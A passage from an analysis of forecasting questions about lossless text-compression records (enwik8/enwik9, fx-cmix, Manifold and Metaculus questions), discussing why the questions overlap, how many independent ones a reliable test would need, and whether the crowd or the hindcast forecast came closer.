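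Even that comparison treats the questions as separate tests, although they overlap. fx-cmix settled the Manifold question and was the starting point for the Metaculus question about 2025, which its successor, fx2-cmix, then decided. If Kaido Orav had stopped working on compression in 2023, both questions might have turned out differently.

A reliable test would need many more questions. Suppose forecasters are too optimistic about compression, so that progress is slower than their median forecast 70% of the time instead of 50%. We would need about 37 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. The 32 AI benchmark questions wouldn't be enough either, since many of them cover the same benchmark on two or three dates, so they aren't independent.

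These forecasts aren't enough to rank the methods either. For enwik9 in 2022, the crowd was closer than the hindcast, mainly because the hindcast used steps from a contest with different rules. For the factor before 2026, the two were almost equal. For the threshold of 1 bit per character, the ranking could depend on how small cmix-neif makes enwik8, which hasn't been published.

Three of the four platform questions covered periods that ended before 2026, so they couldn't test how well forecasters anticipate a jump like the one in summer 2026. Only the 1 bpc question was still open then, and its last forecasts were made in September 2019.
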